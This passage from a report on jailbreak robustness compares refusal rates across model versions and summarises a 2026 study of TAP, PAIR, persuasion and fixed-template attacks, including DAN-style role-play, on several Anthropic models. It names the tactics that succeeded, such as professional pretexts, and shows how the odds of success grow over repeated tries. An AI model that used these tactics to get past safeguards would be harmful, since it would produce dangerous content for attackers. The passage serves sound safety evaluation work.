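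OpenAI uses a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and used automated attacks to find jailbreaks that work on many requests. In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress between versions, but new attacks could succeed at a different rate. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk, and tests of single prompts cannot measure the effect of those rules.

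### Persuasion and role-play on 2026 models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports an outside test that measured persuasion separately from fixed templates. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models using up to four kinds of attack. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

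| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (repeated search) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting, partial tests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one prompt per request | 3.0% | 0.42% | 7.6% |
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The six fixed templates include encodings and a DAN-style role-play prompt. Together they produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if the role-play prompt had produced all of these, it would have succeeded on only 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. DAN-style role-play, the best-known kind of human-written jailbreak, had therefore almost stopped working on these two models.

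Role-play itself may still work. Franco's persuasive prompts could also use role-play and hypothetical settings, but an attacker model wrote a new prompt for each request. The attacks that worked on Fable 5.1 often reworded familiar human tactics, giving a plausible professional reason such as a novelist's need for a violent scene or a compliance team's interest in fraud.

The low rates for persuasion come from one prompt per request, whereas Zeng and colleagues' 92% for GPT-4 allowed up to 400. Over 400 independent tries, Fable 5's rate of 0.42% would become about 81%:

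1 − (1 − 0.0042)^400 ≈ 0.81

The real figure would probably be much lower, partly because repeated failures might reveal the attack, but a rate that looks negligible for one prompt can still matter.

Franco found, surprisingly, that Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade than its predecessor, Fable 5. This is partly because Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the persuasive and search prompts combined, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. But even among persuasive prompts that received an answer, the success rate was 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

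The comparison has a serious weakness, because a newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success of every attack by a similar amount, whereas the difference was much larger for persuasion. But a better attacker could matter more for persuasion, which gets only one try, than for TAP, which can revise a weak prompt. HarmBench's poor results for persuasion, which were probably due in large part to a weak rewriting model, show how large this effect can be.

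The results also depend on the choice of requests and judges. Psychological manipulation was Fable 5.1's weakest subject, with persuasion and TAP together succeeding 45.6% of the time. Some answers that the judges counted as harmful opened with a refusal, then listed manipulation tactics as warning signs to recognise. Franco considers these real failures because the information is the same, but others might accept some of them as educational. The test also left out some safeguards used with deployed models, such as monitoring and filters on answers, which would probably lower the success rates.

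Old prompts would help check the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Franco proposes attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker model. An easier first step would be to take the persuasive prompts already written for each model and send them to the other, several times each. If Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Fable 5 to both sets, the change in attacker could not fully explain the decline. Developers could run the same check before every release, as programmers rerun old tests to check that an update has not brought back a fault.
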